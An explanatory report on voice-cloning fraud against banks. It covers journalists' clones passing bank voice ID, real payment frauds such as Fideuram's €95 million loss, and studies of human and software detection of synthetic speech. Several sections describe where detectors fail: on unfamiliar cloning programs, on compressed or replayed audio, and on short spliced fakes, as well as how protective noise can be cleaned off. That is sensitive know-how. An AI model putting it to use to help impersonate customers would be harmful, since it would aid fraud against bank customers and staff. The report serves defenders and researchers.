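In 2024 the BBC's Shari Vahl tested two British banks, Santander and Halifax, with a clone of her voice that an expert had made from one of her radio interviews. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes playing the cloned sentence "my voice is my password" to each bank's automated system, and both accepted it. She first used studio loudspeakers, then repeated the test with an iPad's speaker, and it worked again.

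Vahl called from her registered phone number, which Santander's system recognised before asking for her voice. She concluded that a criminal would have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. The number may have been an important second check, but she does not report trying from another phone, so her test does not show whether the banks would have refused the same clone from an unknown number.

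After she passed the voice check, Santander's telephone banking service asked Vahl why she was calling. She does not describe moving money, but she warns that the information available at that point is useful to criminals. Her programme had recently interviewed a woman who believed that a fraudster worked for her bank because he knew about transactions on her account. A clone that gives a criminal access only to a list of payments can therefore help them deceive the customer later.

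Santander said it had not seen any fraud resulting from voice ID and that it applied further checks depending on what the customer wanted to do. Halifax said voice ID was optional. Both banks said it was more secure than checks based on what customers know. Halifax belongs to the same banking group as Lloyds, and its statement closely resembled the one Lloyds had given Cox. Halifax and Lloyds may also share a voice system, in which case the tests by Cox and Vahl are not independent evidence about two products.

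The banks' statements about fraud deserve some weight, because customers usually complain when money disappears, and an investigation may then reveal a suspicious call. But a clone that passes looks like a successful customer login in the bank's records. If the caller only listens to the balance and recent payments, the customer may never find out, and the bank will not count the call as fraud.

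## What have criminals done with cloned voices at banks?

Most known losses come from criminals who used a cloned voice to persuade a person to send money. In the largest of the cases below, an Italian private bank sent €95 million abroad in February 2026 after its chairman heard what he thought was the voice of a lawyer he knew. Few confirmed frauds against banks' voice-matching software are publicly known. A major supplier has acknowledged one, but almost no details are available.

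### Getting past the software

In 2023 Brett Beranek, who ran the security and biometrics business at Nuance, told The New York Times that real attacks with fake voices were still extremely rare. Only one had succeeded against a Nuance customer, in October 2022, and it took more than a dozen attempts, according to the article, which the NZ Herald republished. The article does not name the customer, describe the method or say whether any money was lost.

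The bank may have lacked an ordinary check, a count of failed attempts across calls. At three tries per call, the limit HSBC describes to its customers, a dozen failures would take four calls. If the attacker was trying to enter a single account, a bank that kept such a count could have locked the account or warned the customer long before the last attempt.

Nuance sells voice matching, so it has a commercial reason to report few breaches. But the same newspaper heard a similar account from Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of Pindrop, which sells protection against fraudulent callers and so has an incentive to report many. Pindrop reviews voice verification for eight of the ten largest American lenders. Balasubramaniyan said that each call centre it served typically received 1,000 to 10,000 calls from fraudsters a year, and that only "a handful" of them used synthetic voices, all within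 the previous year.

Most of those fake voices were used in calls to human agents at credit card call centres. In one recording from March 2023, a robotic voice told an agent that the caller's card had stopped working. When the agent asked for the caller's name, the agent heard only faint typing, with one keystroke for each letter of the customer's name. The agent passed the call to another department and flagged it as possible fraud.

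Cloning has become cheaper and more convincing since then. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026), an article in the American Bankers Association's magazine, lists account takeover by cloned voice among the threats that banks face but describes no actual case. According to the article, many institutions still see deepfake voice fraud as an emerging threat. Lloyds and Santander said much the same about their own customers when journalists' clones passed the banks' checks.

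There may be more cases than banks know about. Even when a customer notices a loss and complains, staff may blame the loss on stolen details, because the caller will usually have known an account number or a date of birth as well. To discover that the voice was synthetic, someone has to keep the recording, suspect it and have it analysed.

A bank that finds a cloned voice has good reasons to keep quiet, because an announcement would alarm customers and show other criminals that the method works. Even very large frauds can stay secret. The Italian case became public seven months after the money was transferred. A $35 million fraud from 2020 became public only because a court in the United Arab Emirates asked American investigators to help trace part of the money, and Forbes found the papers.

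### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers to secure a deal abroad and said that, for technical reasons, the money had to go through Fideuram's treasury, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

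Someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, then phoned Molesini, who knew Nastasi and recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm gave the names of companies and the foreign accounts to pay. Fideuram's finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instructions, mostly to China and Hong Kong. About €95 million left the bank within a few hours, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Messina had sent no message, and Nastasi knew nothing about the deal.

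Fideuram's internal controls then triggered an alert, and the bank warned other banks and the authorities abroad. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million. Prosecutors in Milan and Lisbon traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal, where a seizure order froze it in May, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). The criminals had converted much of the rest into cryptocurrency.

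Two anonymous sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) said that roughly €53 million of the original €95 million had been recovered and some €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

The Italian reports allow two explanations for the €6 million gap. Either the "more than" €40 million that came back from China was really €46 million, or the "at least" €36 million still missing is really €42 million. It is too early to call €36 million the final loss, as Forbes Italia does, because prosecutors in several countries are still looking for the money. Recovery of the €13 million in Portugal is less certain than that of the money from China, because a court has frozen it and the reports do not say that Fideuram has it back.

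The evidence that AI produced the lawyer's voice is weaker than the headlines suggest. Reuters attributes the claim to anonymous sources, and il Giornale writes that it emerged later. Neither mentions a recording or a forensic test. A human mimic could in principle have made the call, though a cloned voice would plausibly explain how a stranger convinced somebody who knew Nastasi.

Molesini had a message, a call and a set of emails that agreed with one another, but the same gang had produced all three. If he had phoned Messina or Nastasi on a number he already had, the fraud would probably have failed. The finance director was a second person in the chain, but he relied on the chairman's word, so he added no independent confirmation. The gang did not have to break into a computer system, and no voice-matching software was involved.

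Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe. Sky TG24 reports that the person's name may be false. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters.

### Earlier payment frauds

The same method had worked on a much smaller scale in March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from somebody who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, down to the accent, and sent €220,000 to what he thought was a Hungarian supplier. He became suspicious only when the caller asked for another payment. By then the money was being moved to Mexico and other places.

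This account comes from Seemanta Patnaik, a co-founder of the security company SecurEyes, in an article the company sponsored. He calls the case the first reported scam with an AI voice but does not explain how anyone knew that the voice was synthetic. The executive could have exposed the fraud by calling his boss back before the first payment.

In the $35 million fraud of 2020, a caller posing as a company director said that he needed the money for an acquisition, and emails supported his story. Biometric Update's *$35M stolen in voice clone as deepfake tech availability increases* reports that court documents describe the use of voice-cloning technology. Court documents are better evidence than a press interview, but these record what investigators believed when they asked for help, and a trial might have tested that belief. As in the later Fideuram fraud, the call and the forged paperwork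 made each other more believable, and nobody checked with the real director through a separate channel.

Arup lost $25 million in 2024 after a video call with several fake colleagues, so the voice was only part of the deception. Goldstein and Sattar open their article with what seems to be the same case. They describe a finance worker at an unnamed multinational who sent $25 million after a call in the AI-generated voice of the chief financial officer, and they do not mention video. If this is Arup, their account leaves out the fake faces that the fraud also depended on. Either way, the worker relied on a call that the fraudsters had set up and did not confirm the payment with the real executive.

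In 2025 the Italian businessman Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million abroad after a caller posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked for money to free two hostages in the Middle East. The hostages did not exist. Moratti later got nearly all of the money back. He could have checked the story by calling the ministry's public number.

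The two reports differ on how the fraudsters imitated Crosetto. Reuters writes that they used AI to mimic his voice. Il Giornale lists the Moratti case among several earlier frauds and presents the Fideuram fraud as a step up from them because it used an AI-cloned voice. The Moratti case is therefore an impersonation that probably, but not certainly, involved AI.

Investigators can reach firmer conclusions when they find the person who made the clone. In January 2024, tens of thousands of American voters are thought to have received an automated call in President Biden's voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) names the magician who made the audio for $150 and the service he used, ElevenLabs. The published accounts of the payment frauds don't include such specific details.

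### A banker who hung up

An attempt to defraud a Bank of America client with a cloned voice failed in 2023 because the clone was poor. Videos of the client, Kabatznik, speaking at a conference and a fundraiser were online. A caller using a clone of his voice phoned his banker and seemed to want her to move money to a new account. The voice repeated itself, talked over her and used garbled phrases, so she hung up. She received two more calls like it in quick succession and reported them to the bank's security team.

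The New York Times relied on Kabatznik's account of what the banker described, and Bank of America would not discuss the case. The garbled speech makes a synthetic voice likely. The caller had probably also faked Kabatznik's phone number, so the number on the banker's screen would not have exposed the fraud.

The banker prevented the fraud, but afterwards she had no quick way to recognise her real client. She stopped answering Kabatznik's calls and emails, including the real ones, and it took about ten days and a visit to her office to restore contact. A clone good enough to hold a normal conversation would have given her much less reason to hang up.

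### How well do people recognise a clone?

Researchers have asked listeners whether two recordings come from the same person and, separately, whether a recording is human or synthetic. A victim who trusts a familiar voice is in effect answering the first question and may never think of the second.

Barrington and colleagues tested both. They used ElevenLabs' instant cloning to copy the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each. In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question in *VIPBench*, using a different commercial system to clone the voices of 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person".

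| Pair of recordings | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Both the clones and the real voices look much better in the first study. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered all the prompts for the same project. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to another. When Tang and Groh played two segments of a single recording instead, listeners answered "same" 91 per cent of the time.

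The two studies agree better if the clone's score is placed on a scale that runs from a stranger's voice to the real person's:

position = (clone − stranger) / (real − stranger)

This gives (83 − 11) / (100 − 11) ≈ 0.81 for the first study and (59 − 26) / (69 − 26) ≈ 0.77 for the second. The comparison is rough because one study reports medians and the other averages, but in both, a clone was about four-fifths of the way from a stranger to the real person.

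Listeners and software sometimes make different mistakes. Tang and Groh compared their listeners' answers with the similarity scores of eleven speech networks. At the same high score, listeners were less likely to hear the target in a synthetic voice than in a real recording. Software trained only on real speech may therefore accept some clones that a listener would doubt. Wang and colleagues found the reverse with FreeVC's clones, which deceived listeners far more often than they deceived the verifiers.

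In Barrington and colleagues' other test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, also found that people did better than chance. But accuracy slightly better than chance is of little use to a bank. If an agent with the accuracy that Barrington and colleagues measured took 10,000 calls, ten of them from clones, the agent would flag about six of the clones and more than 3,200 genuine customers.

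An agent might do better than this on a long call, because the clips averaged only about five seconds and listeners were more accurate with longer and unscripted ones. But a phone line would probably make the task harder, and practice may not help much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted about 73 per cent of fakes and did only slightly better after hearing examples. Barrington and colleagues point out that earlier experiments like this one, which found accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent, did not use the best commercial cloning tools of their time.

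*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in the opening lines of scam calls about bank fraud, tax and prizes. The 22 participants correctly classified only 37.5 per cent of the 16 clips, which is worse than guessing. The study is too small to support much, and its AI voices were stock voices, not imitations of particular people. The human clips came from two people reading a script, which may be why listeners took most of those for AI. A score that far below 50 per cent would also suggest that listeners heard some difference and misread it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that listeners could not tell the two apart.

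Almost all these experiments used voices that the listeners did not know well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* warns that a clone which convinces strangers may not convince a partner or close friend, who remembers the voice in far more detail. Such familiarity may help families and long-standing colleagues detect a clone, but it did not protect Molesini, who knew the lawyer, or the relatives of the journalist Joanna Stern. In a 2023 demonstration for the American programme 60 Minutes, a clone of a correspondent's voice persuaded one of her colleagues to read out her passport number.

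Context probably explains some of this. A participant in an experiment has been told to listen critically and has nothing else to go on. Molesini had already read a message that made the lawyer's call seem natural, and he believed a deal depended on speed. A moderately good clone may be enough to fool a victim who already expects to hear from that person.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (April 2026) has a separate section on AI. The table shows the totals for all complaints and for those that mentioned AI, along with the types of fraud in which a cloned voice seems most useful.

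| Type of crime | All complaints | All losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | 135 | $30 million |
| Technical and customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | 574 | $19 million |
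| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7 million |

AI-related complaints made up about 2 per cent of the total and 4 per cent of the losses. None of these rows is a count of voice clones, and the FBI does not publish a total for them or for cases in which a clone got past a bank's voice check. In investment fraud, which accounts for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses, criminals also use AI to write messages to victims and make videos of celebrities.

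The closest match to the Fideuram fraud is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a company's payments. The $30 million includes losses from emails written with AI as well as from calls with cloned voices, so the losses from voices alone could be much lower. Losses averaged about $224,000 per AI-related complaint in this group, compared with $122,000 for the others. AI may make these frauds more profitable, but with only 135 AI-related complaints, a few large losses could also explain the difference.

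According to the FBI, victims reported losing over $5 million to "distress" scams, which depend more directly on voice cloning. In these scams, a caller imitates a relative and claims to be in trouble. The bank may never hear the caller's voice, because the customer makes the transfer personally and would pass any identity check.

The FBI report also describes criminals who posed as a bank's support staff to take over customers' accounts, in about 4,700 cases with losses of $360 million. The FBI does not say how many of these callers used AI. They had little need to clone a particular person's voice, because customers rarely know what their bank's support staff sound like. A synthetic voice could still help a gang make more calls or hide an accent.

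All these totals depend on what victims noticed. Someone who never suspects a synthetic voice will not mention AI, and the FBI believes many victims of investment fraud do not realise AI was involved. Some victims are also likely to report AI when the voice was real, since listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment mistook about a third of real voices for AI. Someone who has just lost money to a stranger with a familiar voice might also find it most comfortable to believe the voice was cloned.

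Losses from a single case can also exceed a year of reported losses. Fideuram transferred the equivalent of $108 million, more than three times the AI-related losses from email compromise that American businesses reported in all of 2025. If one such fraud happens one year and none the next, voice fraud will appear to have collapsed when measured by total losses, even if the number of attempts has risen.

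### Growth figures from suppliers

The FBI's complaint centre began recording AI as a separate label only in 2025, so its figures cannot yet show a trend. Companies that sell fraud detection do publish growth rates. Goldstein and Sattar write that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30 per cent in 2025 and that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions grew about 20-fold in 2024, but they cite no source for either figure. Goldstein is the founder and chief executive of a company that sells AI-based fraud intelligence, and Sattar advises it.

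Both figures could be accurate, but a percentage increase doesn't show how many attacks there were, how many succeeded or what they cost, which is what a bank needs to know. A number that starts very low can easily grow by a factor of 20. If a supplier had seen five synthetic voices in 2023, which would fit Pindrop's "handful", the same growth would bring the number to 100. A single large call centre could receive 10,000 calls from ordinary fraudsters in that time.

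A supplier's count will also rise if it signs up more banks, screens more of their calls or installs a more sensitive detector, even if criminals make no more calls than before. Suppliers may differ in what they count as attacks, which can include failed calls, suspicious calls and calls from robots that don't imitate anyone.

Goldstein and Sattar report that roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. A flagged call may not involve a synthetic voice, or any fraud at all. If the software wrongly flagged one genuine call in 1,000, false alarms would make up about three-quarters of the flags. Readers can interpret the figure only if the supplier also reports how many flagged calls investigators later confirmed as fraud.

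## Can software tell a cloned voice from a live one?

Software can detect most clones made by programs it was trained on, but it is much less reliable on those made by other programs. Hong and colleagues, who found that many clones passed a strict voice check, also tested a spoofing detector. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83 per cent on clones from three programs it was trained on and 24.84 per cent on speech from eight others. The EER is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags of real speech.

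### From spectral features to speech models

A spoofing detector scores each recording on how closely it resembles live human speech, regardless of who is speaking, and flags the recording if the score is below a threshold.

Early detectors relied on measurements that engineers had chosen by hand. The program cuts a recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second, measures the energy in a series of frequency bands and condenses the results into a short list of numbers. One statistical model learns which numbers are typical of real speech, and another learns which are typical of fakes. The score for a new recording is

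score = log p(numbers | real) − log p(numbers | fake)

where p is the probability that each model assigns to the numbers. A positive score favours real speech.

Detection based on hand-picked measurements works only if those measurements capture the traces that a synthesiser leaves. Neural networks can learn useful patterns directly from the audio. Two widely used designs, RawNet2 and AASIST, take the raw waveform as input, typically four seconds, or 64,000 values. AASIST also analyses links between patterns at different moments and frequencies.

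The newest detectors start from a self-supervised speech model, which has learned the general structure of speech from unlabelled recordings. One such model, XLS-R, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. Developers add a classifier and train it on recordings labelled real or fake. Hong and colleagues compared all these designs on clones from the three familiar programs.

| Detector | Input to the classifier | EER |
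|---|---|---|
| LFCC + GMM | Hand-made spectral features | 12.43% |
| ResNet34 | Spectrogram | 3.21% |
| RawNet2 | Raw waveform | 2.14% |
| AASIST | Raw waveform | 1.37% |
| XLS-R + AASIST | Features from a self-supervised model | 0.83% |

A low error rate does not show which traces a detector uses. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues tested their company's detector on real sentences in which software had replaced one word. The detector flagged 31 per cent of the sentences from one editing program and 37 per cent of those from another. It flagged all the sentences when the whole file had also passed through the editing program's neural codec. The altered word was the same in both versions, so the detector was evidently responding to traces of the codec throughout the file.

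A detector also depends on the integrity of its training data, which an attacker could corrupt.

### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

ASVspoof is a series of research competitions, begun in 2015, that test detectors on attacks missing from their training data. The fifth, in 2024, drew 53 teams (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026, *ASVspoof 5*). The real speech came from nearly 2,000 people who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. The main test contained 680,774 recordings, about 80 per cent of them fakes made with 16 kinds of attack. The people who made the fakes had tried them on sample detectors and tuned them to be harder to catch.

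The organisers reported the first results in an earlier paper, also called *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). RawNet2 had an EER of 36.04 per cent. AASIST had an EER of 29.12 per cent, compared with 1.37 per cent on Hong and colleagues' familiar clones. The best team that used only the organisers' training data reached 8.61 per cent, and the best team allowed to also use outside data and self-supervised models reached 2.59 per cent.

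Newer fakes were not always harder to detect. For teams restricted to the organisers' data, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an old type of synthesiser that joins snippets of recorded speech, while two recent zero-shot systems were among the easiest. For detectors that used self-supervised models, MaryTTS was one of the easiest attacks and a cloning system called YourTTS was the hardest.

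Compression also affected accuracy. Neural codecs caused the most errors, followed by narrowband codecs like those used on phone calls. The organisers point out that neural codecs and speech-enhancement software can leave traces in real speech that resemble those of a synthesiser. If phone companies or calling apps adopt such software, a detector that relies on these traces could wrongly flag real customers' voices as synthetic.

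The winning entry also shows why a low EER is not enough. The organisers had set a threshold of about −0.64 in advance, on a scale where zero means neutral evidence. The winner's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it would have accepted every recording, including every fake. A simple conversion of the scores fixed most of the problem, and the third-placed team, with an EER of 3.42 per cent, had already calibrated its scores well. A bank therefore has to check a detector's threshold on its own calls, however good the supplier's EER is.

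After the challenge, four of the five best teams in the open category ran their systems on samples from other collections. The systems' EERs were between 3.3 and 4.3 per cent on ASVspoof 5 recordings, but above 10 per cent on every other collection, with one exception. On ASVspoof 2019, which contains older and supposedly easier fakes, the EERs ranged from 16 to 27 per cent. Wang, Delgado and colleagues conclude that current detectors are fitted too closely to particular datasets.

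In January 2026 the organisers were still discussing future editions in general terms. They want more languages, more varied recordings and perhaps a ranking that accounts for calibration. A similar competition, the WildSpoof Challenge 2026, tests detection and speaker verification together.

### Combining a detector with speaker verification

*Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), which describes a WildSpoof entry, explains why neither speaker verification nor clone detection is enough alone. A speaker verification system may accept a good clone, while a clone detector will accept any live human, including an impostor.

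The simplest combination is a chain in which the caller has to pass both checks. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted 82.7 per cent of the clones from the most successful program. If a detector missed 0.83 per cent of them, the share that passed both checks would be

0.827 × 0.0083 ≈ 0.7 per cent

If equally convincing clones came from an unfamiliar program and the detector missed 24.84 per cent of them, about 21 per cent would pass both systems. These figures apply if the two systems make errors independently. The true shares could be higher, because a very good clone may fool both.

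The chain also rejects more genuine customers. If the verifier alone rejected 5 per cent of them, adding a detector would raise the total to 5.8 per cent with the better detector and 28.6 per cent with the worse one, again assuming independent errors.

Other systems merge the two scores into one. One ASVspoof 5 team took the lower score, so that a close voice match could not make up for signs of synthesis. Developers can also train one network for both tasks, but the leading teams kept the tasks separate, using three to 12 networks for detection and only one or two for speaker verification.

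ASVspoof 5 ranked the combined systems by a cost that works out as

cost = 1.58 × genuine callers rejected + 0.16 × strangers accepted + 0.84 × fakes accepted

where each term is a share between 0 and 1. Accepting everybody costs 1. The organisers' verifier had a cost of 0.69 without a detector and 0.68 with AASIST added, so a weak detector made almost no difference. The best entry reached 0.08. It did not report separate scores for its two parts, but the second-placed entry did. With both thresholds set to make its errors equal, it would reject 4.3 per cent of genuine callers and accept 4.3 per cent of strangers and of fakes.

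Progress since then has not solved the problem of unfamiliar material. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chained system for WildSpoof. Its detector had an EER of 0.16 per cent on data similar to its training data, but the team still had trouble with datasets it had not been trained on, including ASVspoof 5.

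### New cloning programs and noisy lines

Hong and colleagues' test of unfamiliar programs used only 326 recordings, 157 real and 169 fake. At an EER of 24.84 per cent, the detector got about 81 wrong. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be roughly 18 to 32 per cent. The fakes came mostly from systems that were closed or available only as demonstrations. Developers usually pick good examples for demonstrations, so ordinary output from the same programs might be easier to detect.

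The detector, which was trained on Mandarin speech, did much better on two English collections from ASVspoof 2021, with EERs of 3.48 and 4.59 per cent. Those collections also contained synthesisers that were not in its training data, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain its failure on the eight newer programs. But the 3.48 per cent is surprisingly good, because the four ASVspoof 5 teams' detectors had EERs of 13 to 26 per cent on a sample of the same collection, despite training on far more varied fakes.

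Noise was easier to deal with. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels raised the EER from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent. When Hong and colleagues added realistic distortions to the training recordings, the EER fell to 2.55 per cent in noise and 0.53 per cent in clean speech. They do not report whether this training also helped with unfamiliar programs.

A much larger test supports this. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) ran eight public detectors on 53,628 English and Spanish recordings, with fakes from ten recent synthesis systems. The best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98 per cent. Four had EERs of 47 per cent or more, close to or worse than guessing. None got below 41 per cent on Seed-VC, a voice converter. The best detector was trained on ASVspoof 5, but another trained on the same data had an EER of 51.53 per cent, so recent training data did not guarantee a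 good result.

Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes, so their results for noise and compression are harder to interpret. White noise lowered the best detector's EER from 26.7 to 17.4 per cent, perhaps because the noise marked those recordings as different from the clean real ones. MP3 compression raised the EER to 48.4 per cent. Reducing the sound to telephone bandwidth raised it only slightly, to 29.5 per cent. A fair test for a bank would put real and cloned speech through the same phone line.

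Tests like these cannot rule out worse results on other fakes. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, propose a way to put an upper limit on a detector's error for a given synthesiser. The tester generates many fakes and records Z, the probability that the detector assigns to each being real. A fake passes when Z is above one half, and for any positive number t,

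share of fakes that pass ≤ average of e^(t × (Z − 0.5))

If Z were 0.1 for every fake and t were 10, the right-hand side would be e⁻⁴, so at most 1.8 per cent of the fakes would pass. The actual method adds a safety margin because the average comes from a limited sample. The limit applies only to the synthesiser and settings the tester sampled, so a bank would have to repeat the test for every new cloning program.

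### Do commercial detectors perform better?

Suppliers argue that public research models are a poor guide to their products, because the products are trained on more data and updated regularly. Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for the supplier Neural Defend, make the most detailed recent case. They ran their detector, ARCAS 290M, on 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections without retraining it for any of them. Its EER on ASVspoof 5 was 0.14 per cent, compared with 2.59 per cent for the winner of the 2024 challenge. Its accuracy was above 99.6 per cent under every type of compression tested, including mobile phone codecs.

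Some independent tests support the suppliers' claims, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. In Speech DF Arena, a comparison run by academics, four other commercial detectors had EERs of 0.38 to 0.79 per cent on ASVspoof 5 data. On a leaderboard run by the company Podonos, ARCAS ranked first of 28 systems, with 99.93 per cent accuracy on recent voice clones.

ASVspoof 5 recordings have been public since the challenge, so a supplier that trains on them will get an inflated score on the same test. When the supplier Reality Defender entered the challenge in 2024, its EER was 5.5 per cent, worse than the winner's. Podonos reduces the risk of inflated scores by keeping its answers private. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, which used real and fake audio circulating that year, the best of eight commercial detectors was right only 89 per cent of the time. Neither these tests nor Neural Defend's own show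 how a product performs on a bank's live calls.

In Neural Defend's other results, a good detector still performed poorly in some languages. In a collection of social media clips, it flagged 79 per cent of the fakes overall but only 23 per cent of those in Russian, a figure based on 44 clips. In another collection, it wrongly flagged 22 per cent of real Polish speech but less than 5 per cent of real speech in each of the other seven languages. A bank whose customers speak several languages should therefore measure false alarms separately for each language.

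Playing a fake through a loudspeaker also made it harder to detect. The detector flagged 99.8 per cent of fakes in their original digital form, but 57.6 per cent after researchers played them aloud and re-recorded them. Selvarajan and colleagues say call centres resemble the conditions in which their detector did well. This comparison is reasonable for injection attacks, but a criminal can also hold a phone to a loudspeaker, as the BBC's Shari Vahl did when she tested two banks.

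The same experiment included real speech replayed through loudspeakers, and the detector accepted 99.4 per cent of it. This counted as correct because a human had originally spoken the words. It would be a failure for a bank that uses a fixed phrase, since a criminal could replay a recording of the customer saying it. A bank needs to know whether a product detects both replays and synthetic speech.

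Detectors are also weak at spotting short fakes inside longer recordings. When less than a tenth of a clip was synthetic, the detector flagged at most 4 per cent of clips. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that general detectors failed on mixtures of human and synthetic speech. Training on such mixtures raised accuracy above 97 per cent, but complex mixtures still caused errors. A bank should therefore check the sentence used for the voice match separately, because genuine speech in the rest of the call could hide a fake.

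### False alarms in a million calls

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly all callers are genuine. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 use clones. At the threshold where a detector has an EER of 0.83 per cent, the expected numbers are

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.0083 ≈ 8,300
clones caught = 100 × 0.9917 ≈ 99

Only about one flagged call in 85 would involve a clone. At an error rate of 24.84 per cent, the detector would raise about 248,000 false alarms and catch 75 clones. The table also lists three results for ARCAS at its standard threshold.

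| Detector and test | False alarms | Clones caught | Flagged calls that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, familiar programs | 8,300 | 99 | 1 in 85 |
| Hong and colleagues, unfamiliar programs | 248,000 | 75 | 1 in 3,300 |
| ARCAS, ASVspoof 5 | 1,600 | 100 | 1 in 17 |
| ARCAS, audio replayed through loudspeakers | 6,300 | 58 | 1 in 110 |
| ARCAS, social media clips | 42,600 | 79 | 1 in 540 |

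If an agent spent three extra minutes on each flagged call, the false alarms would take 80 hours of work in the best case and about 12,400 in the worst. With ten clones per million calls instead of 100, the detector with an EER of 0.83 per cent would still raise 8,300 false alarms, and about one in 840 flagged calls would be a clone.

Even so, a flagged call in the first row is over 100 times more likely to use a clone than an average call, for which the chance is one in 10,000 in this example. In the second row, a flagged call is only three times more likely to use one, which is too little to justify much inconvenience to the customer.

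A bank could use a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more clones. A looser threshold would not necessarily catch many more. In the social media test, 72 per cent of the fakes that ARCAS missed had a fake score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank would also have to flag many genuine callers to catch most of those fakes.

### Spoken challenges

A bank can also ask the caller to do something that cloning software may handle badly. Hong and colleagues cite one example, PITCH, which Mittal and colleagues presented in 2025. The system uses such challenges, with help from AI, to tag suspicious calls.

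The challenge has to be more than an unexpected sentence, since the random numbers in the bank's app did not stop the clones in the Zhejiang tests. Asking for unusual sounds, such as humming or whispering, is more promising, because a program trained mainly on ordinary speech may distort them or fail to copy the speaker's voice.

But unusual speech, such as whispering, also makes it harder to recognise the customer. A bank would do better to check identity on ordinary speech and use the challenge only to look for signs of synthesis. It would then have to confirm that both samples came from the same voice, since an impostor could perform the challenge in their own voice and use a clone for the ordinary speech.

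Some genuine customers would struggle too, especially those with a speech impairment, a bad cold or someone else in the room. Developers can also train synthesisers on the sounds that challenges commonly use. A bank would need to know how often genuine customers fail before relying on the method, and would need to repeat its tests as cloning programs improve.

### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A cloning service can add a watermark, a faint pattern that people do not notice but software can find. A bank with the right detector could then recognise speech from that service without judging whether it sounds artificial.

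The main advantage of a watermark is that its false-alarm rate could be very low. If the watermark were a 32-bit code and real speech matched each bit independently half the time, about one genuine recording in 4.3 billion would match the full code by chance. In practice, chance matches are more common because the detector has to tolerate some bits damaged by phone codecs, background noise or loudspeakers.

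Watermarks help a bank detect only the clones made by services that add them. Someone who runs an open cloning model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. If 40 per cent of clones came from services with watermarks, and 90 per cent of those watermarks survived the phone call, the bank would catch 36 per cent of all clones. A watermark is strong evidence that speech is synthetic, but its absence is only weak evidence that the caller is human.

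### Protective noise in public recordings

People who publish recordings can try to make them harder to clone by adding calculated changes that listeners barely notice. These changes shift the vocal characteristics that a cloning program extracts, so the clone sounds like somebody else. This method stopped nearly all the clones in the *ClearMask* tests.

That result applies when the criminal clones the recording as it is. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three protection methods against six cloning systems to see what happens if the criminal tries to clean the recording first. Existing clean-up techniques could remove much of the disturbance, but they also damaged some of the detail that a cloning program needs, so the protection still had some effect. Fan and colleagues then built a clean-up method that restored more of this detail, and the clones became closer to the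 real speaker.

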